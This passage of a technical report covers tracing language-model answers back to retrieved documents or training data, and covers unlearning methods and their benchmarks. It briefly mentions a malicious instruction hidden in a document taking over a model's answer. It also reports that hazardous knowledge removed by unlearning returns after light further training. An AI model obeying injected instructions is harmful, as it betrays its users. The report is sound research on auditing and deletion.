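where vⱼ is 1 if sentence j was present and 0 if it was not. The weight wⱼ is the sentence's score. Because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, the fitting procedure favours solutions in which most scores are zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Both this method and leave-one-out can score a single statement instead of the whole answer.

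ContextCite predicted the effect of deletions better than attention weights or text similarity did. When a malicious instruction hidden in a document had taken over the model's answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite did much worse at separating memory from documents. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, it scored 0.507 on Qwen 7B, where 0.5 is guessing, and leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across their six models. Deleting a passage removes support for an answer but doesn't supply a competing value. If two memos give Heron's budget as €4.2 million, deleting either one changes little because the other remains. If the figure is also in the weights, deleting both may still leave the answer unchanged. ContextCite is still useful for finding which passage contributed most to an answer, but a low contribution score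 is weak evidence that the answer came from memory.

### What decides between memory and a document

How often citations are unfaithful depends partly on how readily a model accepts a document that contradicts its weights. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested how readily models accept such documents, using 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. The percentages are how often each model adopted the false answer.

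| Model | Document shown at once | Shown after the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The last column comes from a separate run on 100 of the questions. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five did so essentially every time. This instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study. The drop in the second column may be partly due to the prompt, which introduced the document with "New source disagrees". The models also answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document, so on many questions they had little correct knowledge for the document to contradict.

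Familiar facts were harder to override. After Claude had given its own answer, it switched to the false answer on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 72% of questions about popular ones. Augenstein reports that a fact's tendency to change over time predicts resistance better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a subject's database entry and found no such effect, but most of those questions concerned facts that never change. If Augenstein's result holds more widely, models would be hardest to correct on the kind of fact that organisations put in a document store to keep current.

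Models are also less likely to adopt implausible values, which fits the effect of distance in the replacement test. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for a particular use. The correct answer was 30 milligrams, but the model answered 20 without a document. It answered 45 when an altered document gave that value, but went back to 20 when the document gave 300. Across about 1,300 questions, models followed a document less often the further its value was from the truth, and also the more probability they had given to their own answer.

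Instructions about which source to use work less well when passages are longer and more realistic. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. When told to use only the passage, the model scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages that agreed with its knowledge. Jeripity Venkata found near-perfect compliance, and the results may differ because Sun and colleagues used longer passages and made the model choose among four options. They also found that such conflicts bias models that grade other models' answers, so an auditor can't assume that a language model will judge a citation from the document alone.

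How much a model relies on memory rather than the document also varies between models, and even between questions about the same fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open-weight models and found that larger ones generally relied more on memory. Replacing a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the document. Rewording the question alone could change how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points, so a company that tests its system with only one style of question could get a misleading result.

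Private facts such as Heron's budget should cause fewer problems, unless the company has also trained the model on them. In the replacement test, 13.2% of the values that Qwen 7B could produce without documents came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the values it could not.

### What an auditor can establish

If a retrieval log records every passage the model received, an auditor can rule out any document that isn't in it. The auditor can also judge whether the cited passage, as it was worded at the time, supports the claim.

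*LMLineage* (2026) describes software that records the retrieved documents, tool results and saved notes behind an answer, then matches each sentence of the answer to the most similar text among them. This helps an auditor find the likely source quickly, but similarity is only evidence that the text supports the sentence, not that it caused the model to write it.

To test whether a document produced the answer, the auditor has to run the model again. A sensible first step is to ask the question without any documents. If the model can't give the figure, the figure probably didn't come from memory. The auditor can then change the figure in the saved passages and see whether the answer changes. Because this test uses only the model's answers, it works with models available only through a provider, whereas the entropy method needs probabilities that such providers generally don't disclose. The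 test does require the full prompt and the same model version and settings, so a log that keeps only document titles isn't enough. The auditor should also repeat the unedited prompt a few times, since some models vary their answers by chance.

An auditor can run the same tests on a long prompt if someone has saved it, but the log rules out few documents, and the tests are harder to carry out and interpret. To replace Heron's budget, the auditor has to find every copy of the figure, including "4,200,000" in a spreadsheet, and any total from which the model could work it out. Missing one would make a claim drawn from a document look like one drawn from memory, as the unedited titles did.

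Removing text also becomes expensive. A collection of 500,000 tokens might contain 25,000 sentences. At $8 per million tokens, without caching, leave-one-out would cost about $100,000 per answer. ContextCite with 32 runs would cost about $64, though a text this long would probably need more runs. Changing a figure and repeating the question once would cost $4, compared with four cents for a retrieval prompt of 5,000 tokens.

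Researchers have found ways to measure the influence of each part of a prompt with less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with a smaller model, with some loss of accuracy. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a method once on the model's attention patterns, so it doesn't need a new set of deletions for every answer. More detailed methods are still hard to run on long texts. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which scores individual tokens, already treats 2,048 tokens as computationally demanding. Splitting the text into overlapping pieces nearly halved the running time but made the scores somewhat less accurate.

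The rate of unfaithful citations in very long prompts is also unknown. The replacement test used at most ten passages, and the rate did not change significantly between one and ten. An organisation that relies on citations to a whole folder would have to measure the rate itself, by changing known figures in its own documents and counting how often the answers change to match.

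## Tracing an answer back to training data

If the Heron memo is in the context window, an auditor can change the figure and ask again. If the company trained the memo into the weights, the equivalent test is to retrain the model without it, which is practical for a small adapter but far too expensive for a large model. Auditors can instead estimate the effect of leaving out each training document, search the training data for text that matches the answer, or, if the developer prepared the model for it, prompt the model for its source.

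### Estimating the effect of leaving out a document

The influence of a training example z on an output y is the change in the output's loss if z were left out:

influence(z, y) = L(y; θ₋z) − L(y; θ),

where θ are the model's weights and θ₋z are the weights it would have had without z. A positive value means that training on z made the output more likely. The auditor supplies an output, the weights and the training examples, and gets back a ranked list of examples.

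Calculating this directly would take one new training run per example. Influence functions, a statistical technique that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimate it from the finished model. Let g_z and g_y be the gradients for z and y, which list how each loss would change if each weight moved slightly. At the end of an ideal training run, the gradients of all N examples cancel out. Removing z leaves a small imbalance, and the weights settle about H⁻¹g_z / N away from where they were. Combining that shift with g_y gives

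influence(z, y) ≈ (1/N) g_yᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

H is the Hessian, a table showing how the slope of the average training loss with respect to each weight changes as any weight changes. The formula uses its inverse because the same push moves the weights further where the loss is flat than where it curves steeply. For a model with eight billion weights, H has 64 quintillion entries, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert.

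Researchers therefore approximate it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a compact approximation of H to handle models with up to 52 billion weights, but could search only a fraction of the pretraining data. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers. Their method, TrackStar, searched all 365 million passages used to pretrain a model with eight billion weights, using an index of 87 terabytes.

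More recently, *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduced the storage needed by saving each compressed gradient as the product of two thin tables, much as LoRA does with changes to the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, an index of about 1.4 terabytes handled 1,000 queries in 14 minutes. Building the index still requires a gradient for every example, and the method has not been tested on the full pretraining data of a large model.

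The estimates are also rough. The formula assumes that training ended at the lowest point of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that influence functions poorly match the results of removing one example and retraining. Li and colleagues checked their influence estimates on a small GPT-2 model with 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 examples one at a time and retrained with 50 different random seeds. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was about 0.40, where 1 is a perfect ranking. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of changing a language model's training data.

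Even a perfect estimate could mislead an auditor, because if ten training documents give Heron's budget, each can have an influence near zero. Duplicates cause the same problem when an auditor deletes passages from a prompt.

#### Similar documents and influential documents

The document that most resembles an answer may have had little influence on it. Chang and colleagues asked their model where Alemayehu Shumye had died, and it correctly answered Addis Ababa. A text search would favour a page that names both Shumye and the city, but TrackStar ranked a biography of Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California, as the most influential passage. The model may have guessed the city from Shumye's first name, in which case passages about other people with that name would have influenced the answer more than any record of his death.

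Chang and colleagues found the same pattern across 5,415 facts. They scored each search method 1 for a fact if the top passage stated it, ½ if the second passage was the first to do so, and so on. BM25, the keyword search, averaged 0.687 and TrackStar 0.338. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage. BM25's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.83 percentage points, and TrackStar's by 2.11.

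That second measure favours TrackStar somewhat, because gradients predict the effect of this kind of small extra training step. It also can't show what effect a passage had when the model first trained on it. Once a model has learned a fact from a passage, training on that passage again may change little, so the passage may score low even though it was the source of the fact. Some top results were also noise. For the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, TrackStar's top result was a page about a gaming podcast.

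A training text can also closely resemble an answer but have little influence on it because of word order. Grosse and colleagues found that a training text's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases were in the reverse order of the query's. This fits the finding that models trained on "A is B" often can't recall A when given B. For example, a sentence that gives the budget before naming Heron would look very similar to an answer about Heron's budget but might have contributed almost nothing to it.

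#### Removing the traced data and retraining

In 2026, two groups retrained small models to check whether influence functions identify training data that affects a model's behavior. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 points of English grammar, such as agreement between a noun and "himself" or "herself". They used five models with 67 million weights each to rank about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence on the models' preference for grammatical sentences. They set aside sentences that contained the construction being studied, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained the models from the same starting point.

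For every model and every point of grammar, accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the traced sentences did. The effect was also specific, because removing the sentences traced for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. This is good evidence that influence functions can find a large group of sentences that matters for a general skill, but weak evidence that they can find the one memo behind a budget figure.

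Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested facts in *Under the Influence* and got weaker results. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one part. The first model knew about 660 of the tested facts, and the second knew all but 261 of those. The removed sentences evidently mattered for those 261 facts, so a reliable trace should have ranked those sentences near the top.

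With the most consistent of three approximations, only 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten named both parts of the fact, while 66% named just one. Some of the latter may be real causes, since a model whose training text often includes "Paris" becomes more likely to answer "Paris". Others look like artefacts. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a scaling step that gives a single name more weight in a very short text. An auditor using such a list to find the source of a fact would have to read each result and expect many of them not to state the fact.

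### Searching the training data for matching text

Text search takes only the model's response as input and returns the parts that appear word for word in the training data, with the documents that contain them. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built such a search for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the largest of these models, with 32 billion weights, the search covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

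The search is fast because the software indexes the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match for the words "built for the 1962 World Fair", the software finds where they would fall in the list and checks the entries on either side. It does this from every position in the response at once and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then keeps the longest and rarest phrases, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It ranks these documents by how well they match the question and response as a whole. Tracing a typical response of 458 tokens took 4.5 seconds on a server without specialised AI chips.

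If a phrase in a model's output matches a training document, the model had the chance to learn the phrase from that document. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output, or even that the document supports it. The phrase may be common, or the document may quote a claim to reject it.

The absence of a match is also weak evidence. If the memo reads "Heron's budget is €4.2 million" and the model answers "Heron can spend 4.2 million euros", the search may find nothing useful. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows the same weakness in code. Renaming variables broke long matches into short pieces that many files shared, so OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. A method that compares sets of small fingerprints performed much better.

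The important part of an answer may be too short to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to an OLMo model's moral judgments. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% were in the decision. Part of the difference is probably because the decision was much shorter than the reasoning, but other details a reader might want to trace, such as a budget figure, are short too.

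### Training a model to name its sources

A developer can also train a model to name the source document when it answers, without searching. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining a model with 1.1 billion weights on 100,000 synthetic documents about fictitious people, each with an identifier. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the documents, paired with answers and identifiers, and tested it on questions about the other half.

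With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. When it was right, it put the correct identifier first 47.3% of the time. Placing the identifier only at the end of each document worked poorly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. This placement worked much better when the model first recited the rest of the document.

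These documents were lists of simple statements. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used real web pages, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, along with invented documents that no model could have read before. It compared two ways of teaching a model to cite documents. One adds each document's title to its text. In the other, called active indexing, a language model writes extra training examples. Some examples name a document and ask about its contents, and others combine facts from several documents and cite each one. The table shows how often the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 gave correct citations.

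| Documents | No extra pretraining | Titles added | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

For the first two rows, a citation counted as right if the document supported the claim. For the other rows, it had to be the exact document the question was based on. Active indexing helped a lot, but at least about two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. The method also needed seven times as much synthetic text as original text. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93.0 out of 100 for its answers about scientific papers, but none of its citations to them were right. Unlike the other models, it could cite titles that didn't exist.

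The model might guess a title that sounds like the answer, and the high starting score on Wikipedia suggests that it does. Huang and colleagues tested for this in a separate run with only the invented documents, where 46.7% of citations were correct. In the hardest group of questions, hundreds of other titles resembled the answer more closely than the right one did, but 40.0% of citations were still correct, so guessing can't explain most of the success.

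Neither study removed a cited document and retrained the model to see whether the answer changed, so a correct citation doesn't show that the model got the fact from that document. The same is true of citations to retrieved passages. A company that trained its model on two memos giving the same budget could get a citation to either one.

### Who can audit the weights

Each method depends on access that most users don't have.

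| Method | Training data | Weights | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence estimation | Every example to be ranked | Required | A gradient for every example, and storage for the index |
| Text search | The full text, indexed | Not required | For 4.6 trillion tokens, one server with 40 terabytes of disk |
| Naming sources | Required to prepare the model and check its citations | Required for training | Extra training, then very little per answer |

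The developer has all the data and weights, so it can use any of the three methods. It could also build the model to make tracing easier. For example, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) proposes tying particular neurons to particular sources.

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model has the weights and its own documents, but usually not the pretraining data, so it can trace an answer only to the documents it added. Before trying influence functions, it should ask the original model the same question. If that model already gives the answer, fine-tuning may not be the source. If it doesn't, the company can fine-tune again without the Heron memo and see whether the figure disappears, preferably several times because training runs vary. Retraining measures the memo's effect directly, while influence functions only estimate it. A company that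 fine-tunes through a provider's service can also run these tests and search its own documents for matching text, but without the weights it can't calculate the gradients that influence functions need.

An outsider with access only to a commercial model's answers can't use influence estimation or text search. With a downloaded open-weight model, the outsider could calculate the influence a suspected document would have had, but couldn't tell whether the developer had trained on it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, as Huang and colleagues point out, but a summary doesn't provide the text that either method needs.

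Independent audits of pretraining are therefore largely limited to models with public training data, such as OLMo, and to small models that researchers train themselves. Such research is affordable, at least at that scale. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU hours for their whole project, including failed runs, and did the tracing with an open-source library. An outside auditor of a leading commercial model would need the developer to run the trace or provide access to both the weights and the training data.

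## Deleting knowledge from a trained model

The only sure way to remove a document's influence from a model's weights is to retrain the model without the document, which is usually too expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods can stop a model from giving an answer, but they often damage related knowledge, and a little further training can bring the answer back.

### Deleting a record and suppressing an answer

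Unlearning methods try to imitate retraining. Suppose F is the forget set, such as the Heron memo, and θ₋F are the weights the model would have had without it. An unlearning method starts from the trained model and looks for new weights θ′ such that, for any question x and answer y,

p_θ′(y | x) ≈ p_θ₋F(y | x).

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard. Because training runs vary, the unlearned model should, strictly speaking, be indistinguishable from the range of models that retraining could produce.

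By this standard, deletion means removing the record, whether or not the model can still give the answer. If three other training documents give Heron's budget, a model retrained without the memo may still state it, but the deletion has succeeded. A model that has learned to reply "I can't discuss Heron" no longer gives the answer but may still contain the record.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular data and reserves "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or ability. Untraining is closer to what someone wants when they ask a company to erase their data. A developer worried about pathogen protocols needs to remove the ability, whichever documents it came from.

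### What the law asks

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, for example when they withdraw their consent to its use, but it doesn't mention model weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, advised in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain the data through queries, using means they are reasonably likely to use. An authority may order a developer that used personal data unlawfully to erase the training data or even the model.

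Copyright law can create a similar demand. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, which had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songwriters. According to a law firm's summary, Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts of them in response to simple requests. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court treated both the memorisation and the output as reproduction under copyright law. The legal exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself.

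Another law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. A filter that blocks the lyrics in the model's output might satisfy the order against reproduction, but it would not satisfy the order against storage because the weights would be unchanged. If the ruling stands, suppressing memorised copyrighted text in a model's answers may not be enough, at least in Germany.

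### Methods of unlearning

#### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, so the simplest way to undo it is to raise the loss on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η∇L_F(θ),

where L_F is the average of −log p_θ(y | x) over that set. This loss has no upper limit, because −log p grows without bound as p approaches zero. The algorithm therefore keeps pushing after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the model may lose the ability to write sentences at all. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, give an example in which the output was the word "keen" over and over. A common variant also minimises the loss on the retain set, which limits the damage but doesn't remove its cause.

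#### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from 2024, weakens the push as the model forgets. It minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) E_F [ log(1 + (p_θ(y | x) / p_θ₀(y | x))^β) ],

where θ₀ are the original weights, E_F is an average over the forget set and β is a constant. If r is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, each step has the same direction as in gradient ascent but is multiplied by

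2r^β / (1 + r^β).

This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and approaches zero as r does, but it falls slowly. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it is still 0.18 when the answer has become ten billion times less likely.

#### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), also from 2024, changes how the model processes the forget set internally instead of lowering the probability of particular words. At a chosen layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, h. RMU minimises

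E_F ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α E_R ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²,

where ‖·‖² is a squared distance, u is a random direction fixed in advance, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight given to the retain set, R. The first term replaces the model's representation of hazardous text with something close to noise, so later layers have little to work with. The second keeps its representation of other text where it was.

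#### Newer methods

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, tell the algorithm when to stop. Their loss for a text of N tokens is

(1/N) ∑ₜ max(0, τ log V − H(pₜ)),

where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and H(pₜ) is the entropy of its prediction at position t. Entropy can't exceed log V. With τ = 0.7, the loss stops pushing on a token once the prediction there reaches 70% of the maximum uncertainty. Before each forgetting step, BLADE also takes three steps of ordinary training on the retain set to repair damage.

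BLADE puts all these changes in an adapter. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues point out that disabling the adapter leaves the original model intact, which makes mistakes easy to reverse. But the original weights still hold everything the model was supposed to forget, so an operator that needs to delete a record, not just suppress an answer, can't rely on this version of the method.

Lu and colleagues' method, DareU, trains a small classifier to predict which data owner's material an answer came from. The language model then answers questions about the forget set, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the classifier no longer attributes the answers to the owners who asked for deletion. Meaningless text doesn't automatically earn a high reward, so the method is less likely to destroy the model's ability to write coherently.

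### How researchers measure forgetting

#### Invented authors

TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Since the authors are invented, no model could have learned about them in pretraining. Researchers can therefore produce the ideal result for comparison by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on only the other authors.

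TOFU's main measure, forget quality, is a p-value. For each question about a forgotten author, researchers calculate

R = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer),

after adjusting each probability for the answer's length. A model that remembers an author gives low values of R. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the unlearned and retrained models' distributions of R:

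D = maxᵣ |F_unlearned(r) − F_retrained(r)|,

where F(r) is the share of questions with R no higher than r. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two distributions were really the same, so a high value is good. But a high value only means that the test found no clear difference. The 1% forget set has just 40 questions, too few to reveal a small one.

Many later studies also score how closely a model's answer matches the reference text. Lu and colleagues removed knowledge of 10% of the authors from a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights and measured the share of each reference answer's words that the model reproduced in order.

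| Model | Forgotten authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.901 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.381 | 0.917 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 |
| Trained to reply "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0.804 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 |

The target score is 0.381, not zero. When asked which of an author's books showed the influence of his father's job as a radiologist, the retrained model repeated the wording of the question and made up a title. A model that refuses to answer scores much lower, and Lu and colleagues point out that its refusals reveal whose data the operator deleted. DareU came closest to the retrained model overall, though its score on the authors it was meant to retain fell about 12% from the original.

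Judged against a retrained model, BLADE forgets too much. After it removed 5% of the authors from a model of one billion weights, the model gave the true answers a probability of 0.015, compared with 0.127 for a retrained model, and sometimes produced strings of meaningless tokens. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider such strings safer than a plausible wrong answer. Their overall score rises as a model forgets more, so BLADE scores 0.800 and the retrained model 0.676. However, BLADE's strange output could reveal which authors were deleted, just as a refusal would.

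#### Questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge

WMDP, also from 2024, has about 3,700 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions leave out the most dangerous details and cover related knowledge that someone planning an attack would probably need. A successful method lowers a model's accuracy on these questions to about 25%, the level of guessing, while preserving its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge.

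Misdirection does well on this measure. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a close variant of RMU on Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights. Its accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, while its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. Unlike TOFU, WMDP has no retrained model for comparison, because making one would require repeating the pretraining. A score of 25% therefore shows that the model no longer picks the right options, but it does not show that the knowledge has gone.

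### Damage to related knowledge

A general test such as MMLU can hide the loss of knowledge closely related to what was deleted. Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 deletion methods to Llama 3.1 8B. They measured its accuracy on WMDP's biology and computer security questions separately from its accuracy on ordinary academic questions about virology, college biology and computer security. The table shows what share of its original accuracy the model lost.

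| Method | WMDP questions | Related academic questions |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive RMU, a later variant | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% |

Even RMU, the most selective of these methods, removed a good deal of legitimate knowledge about biology and computer security. This resembles the interference Kaplan and colleagues found between similar facts when they taught models new ones.

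Ataee and Triantafillou also looked inside the models. They calculated how sensitive the loss on a given body of text is to each weight θᵢ,

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²,

and how much these values changed after unlearning. RMU changed them by 7.1% on the hazardous text, 6.0% on related text and 0.2% on general text. For several other methods, the change was larger on related text than on the target. Across the 12 methods, however, this internal measure of selectivity had almost no correlation with the one based on accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a change in sensitivity doesn't prove removal, so an auditor can't yet certify a deletion by inspecting the weights.

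The same method can also behave differently on another model. RMU was fairly selective on Llama, but on Zephyr it changed related text at least as much as the target, and it barely changed Qwen3-32B. A developer therefore has to repeat the tests on its own model.

Company documents are likely to be hard to delete selectively because they resemble one another. In MUSE News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, the articles to forget and the articles to keep use very similar vocabulary. After BLADE, the model scored 0.545 on questions about the forgotten articles, compared with 0.324 for a retrained model. Deleting one project's budget while keeping twenty others could be difficult for the same reason.

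Deletion requests also arrive one at a time, so damage to the model can build up. BLADE's overall score on MUSE News stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 through four successive deletions. The best competing method started at 0.58 but fell to 0.02 after two.

The choice of direction in misdirection can also affect how a model judges sentiment. Dang and colleagues replaced RMU's random direction with one that the model associates with positive sentiment. WMDP accuracy still fell to 26.5%, but the share of negative texts that the model labelled correctly dropped from 82.5% to 43.9%. They describe this as either a useful way to control a model or a hidden risk. Someone who tested only for forgetting and general knowledge could miss this side effect.

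### Facts that the model can still infer

A model may lose a fact but keep others that imply it. If it loses Heron's budget but retains the department's total and every other project's budget, a user can work out the missing figure by subtraction.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested this with 200 facts that each of two models already knew, taken from a database built largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning a fact, they questioned the model about related people, places and things and collected its confident answers into a chain of up to three links. Another language model then rated from 0 to 5 how well those answers supported the deleted fact. The score for a method was the average of

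(rating before − rating after) / rating before,

so 1 means that no support remained.

The score was usually at least 20% lower than when the judge considered only the model's direct answer about the fact. SCRUB trains a model to disagree with a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere. In one setting on Llama 3 8B, its score dropped from 0.96 to 0.66, and it also changed the model's answers on 85% of the neighbouring facts that it should have left alone. Methods that preserved the neighbouring facts tended to leave the supporting facts in place too.

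This is a serious problem if the goal is to suppress an answer, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to delete a record. A model retrained without a fact could also contain enough information to imply it, and would still meet the retraining standard. Some of the inferences are also weak. In one example, the judge inferred that an architecture firm had designed a building because the model linked the firm to the company that owned the building. An organisation that needs to prevent a fact from being inferred has to put the supporting facts in the forget set and accept a larger loss of useful knowledge.

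### Knowledge that returns after further training

A relearning test trains an unlearned model a little further and checks whether the forgotten material returns. If the training data includes the forgotten facts, the model may just be learning them again, so it needs to be compared with a retrained model given the same training. Faster recovery in the unlearned model suggests that it had kept some of the material. A stricter test leaves the target facts out of the training data, so any that return must have survived in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this approach in an early study and found that training on unrelated subjects could undo unlearning.

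#### The role of sentence structure

Whether new training data is on the same topic as the deleted knowledge seems to matter less for recovery than earlier researchers thought. They considered it the main factor, but Yoon and colleagues re-examined an influential test of this idea and found that the model had been trained for more steps on the on-topic data. With equal training, much of that data's advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much as passages about the books.

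They then ran their own experiment on TOFU. After a model had unlearned ten authors, they trained it either on other facts about those authors or on questions that used the same sentence pattern as the target questions but asked for different authors' names. The questions consistently brought back more of the forgotten names than the facts did. When the model had unlearned through 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions restored names quickly and the facts restored none. The new training data didn't contain the restored names, so they must have remained in the weights, and unlearning had suppressed a type of answer without deleting the names.

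The comparison may overstate the importance of sentence structure. The on-topic data went from an author's name to a detail such as a birthplace, while the test went from details to the name. Models often fail to recall a fact in the reverse of its trained order, so the on-topic data was unlikely to help. The practical remedy is the same either way. Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which reduced later recovery and made forgetting faster.

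#### Recovery in newer tests

Ataee and Triantafillou gave 11 of their unlearned models the same modest amount of further training. RMU's accuracy on the WMDP questions rose by 27.4 percentage points and adaptive RMU's by 30.2. Models that gradient ascent had reduced to guessing had lost 55.1% of their accuracy, which implies that the original model scored about 56%. On that estimate, RMU had removed about 27 points and adaptive RMU about 30, so further training restored essentially all of the lost accuracy.

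Models treated with gradient ascent or one of two other destructive methods regained at most 1.2 points, but they had lost much of their general ability and could no longer learn normally, so their low recovery isn't evidence of better deletion. Three further methods showed almost no recovery because they had barely removed anything. A relearning score is therefore meaningful only alongside evidence that the model forgot the target and still works.

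The newer methods are also vulnerable to relearning. After one pass of training on the forget set, BLADE's overall score on TOFU fell by an average of 69%, and its closest competitor's by 61%. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report no retrained model for comparison, so part of the drop may reflect new learning rather than recovered knowledge. Lu and colleagues made that comparison and found that DareU recovered the forgotten answers more slowly than gradient ascent, NPO or a model trained to refuse, but faster than a retrained model. DareU is probably closer to deletion than the other three methods, though still short of it.

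Some suppressed answers return without any training. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) examined models altered by targeted edits to a few weights, rather than by the fine-tuning methods described above. It found that 38.6% of alternative ways of splitting the same question into tokens brought back the earlier answer.

### When suppression may be enough

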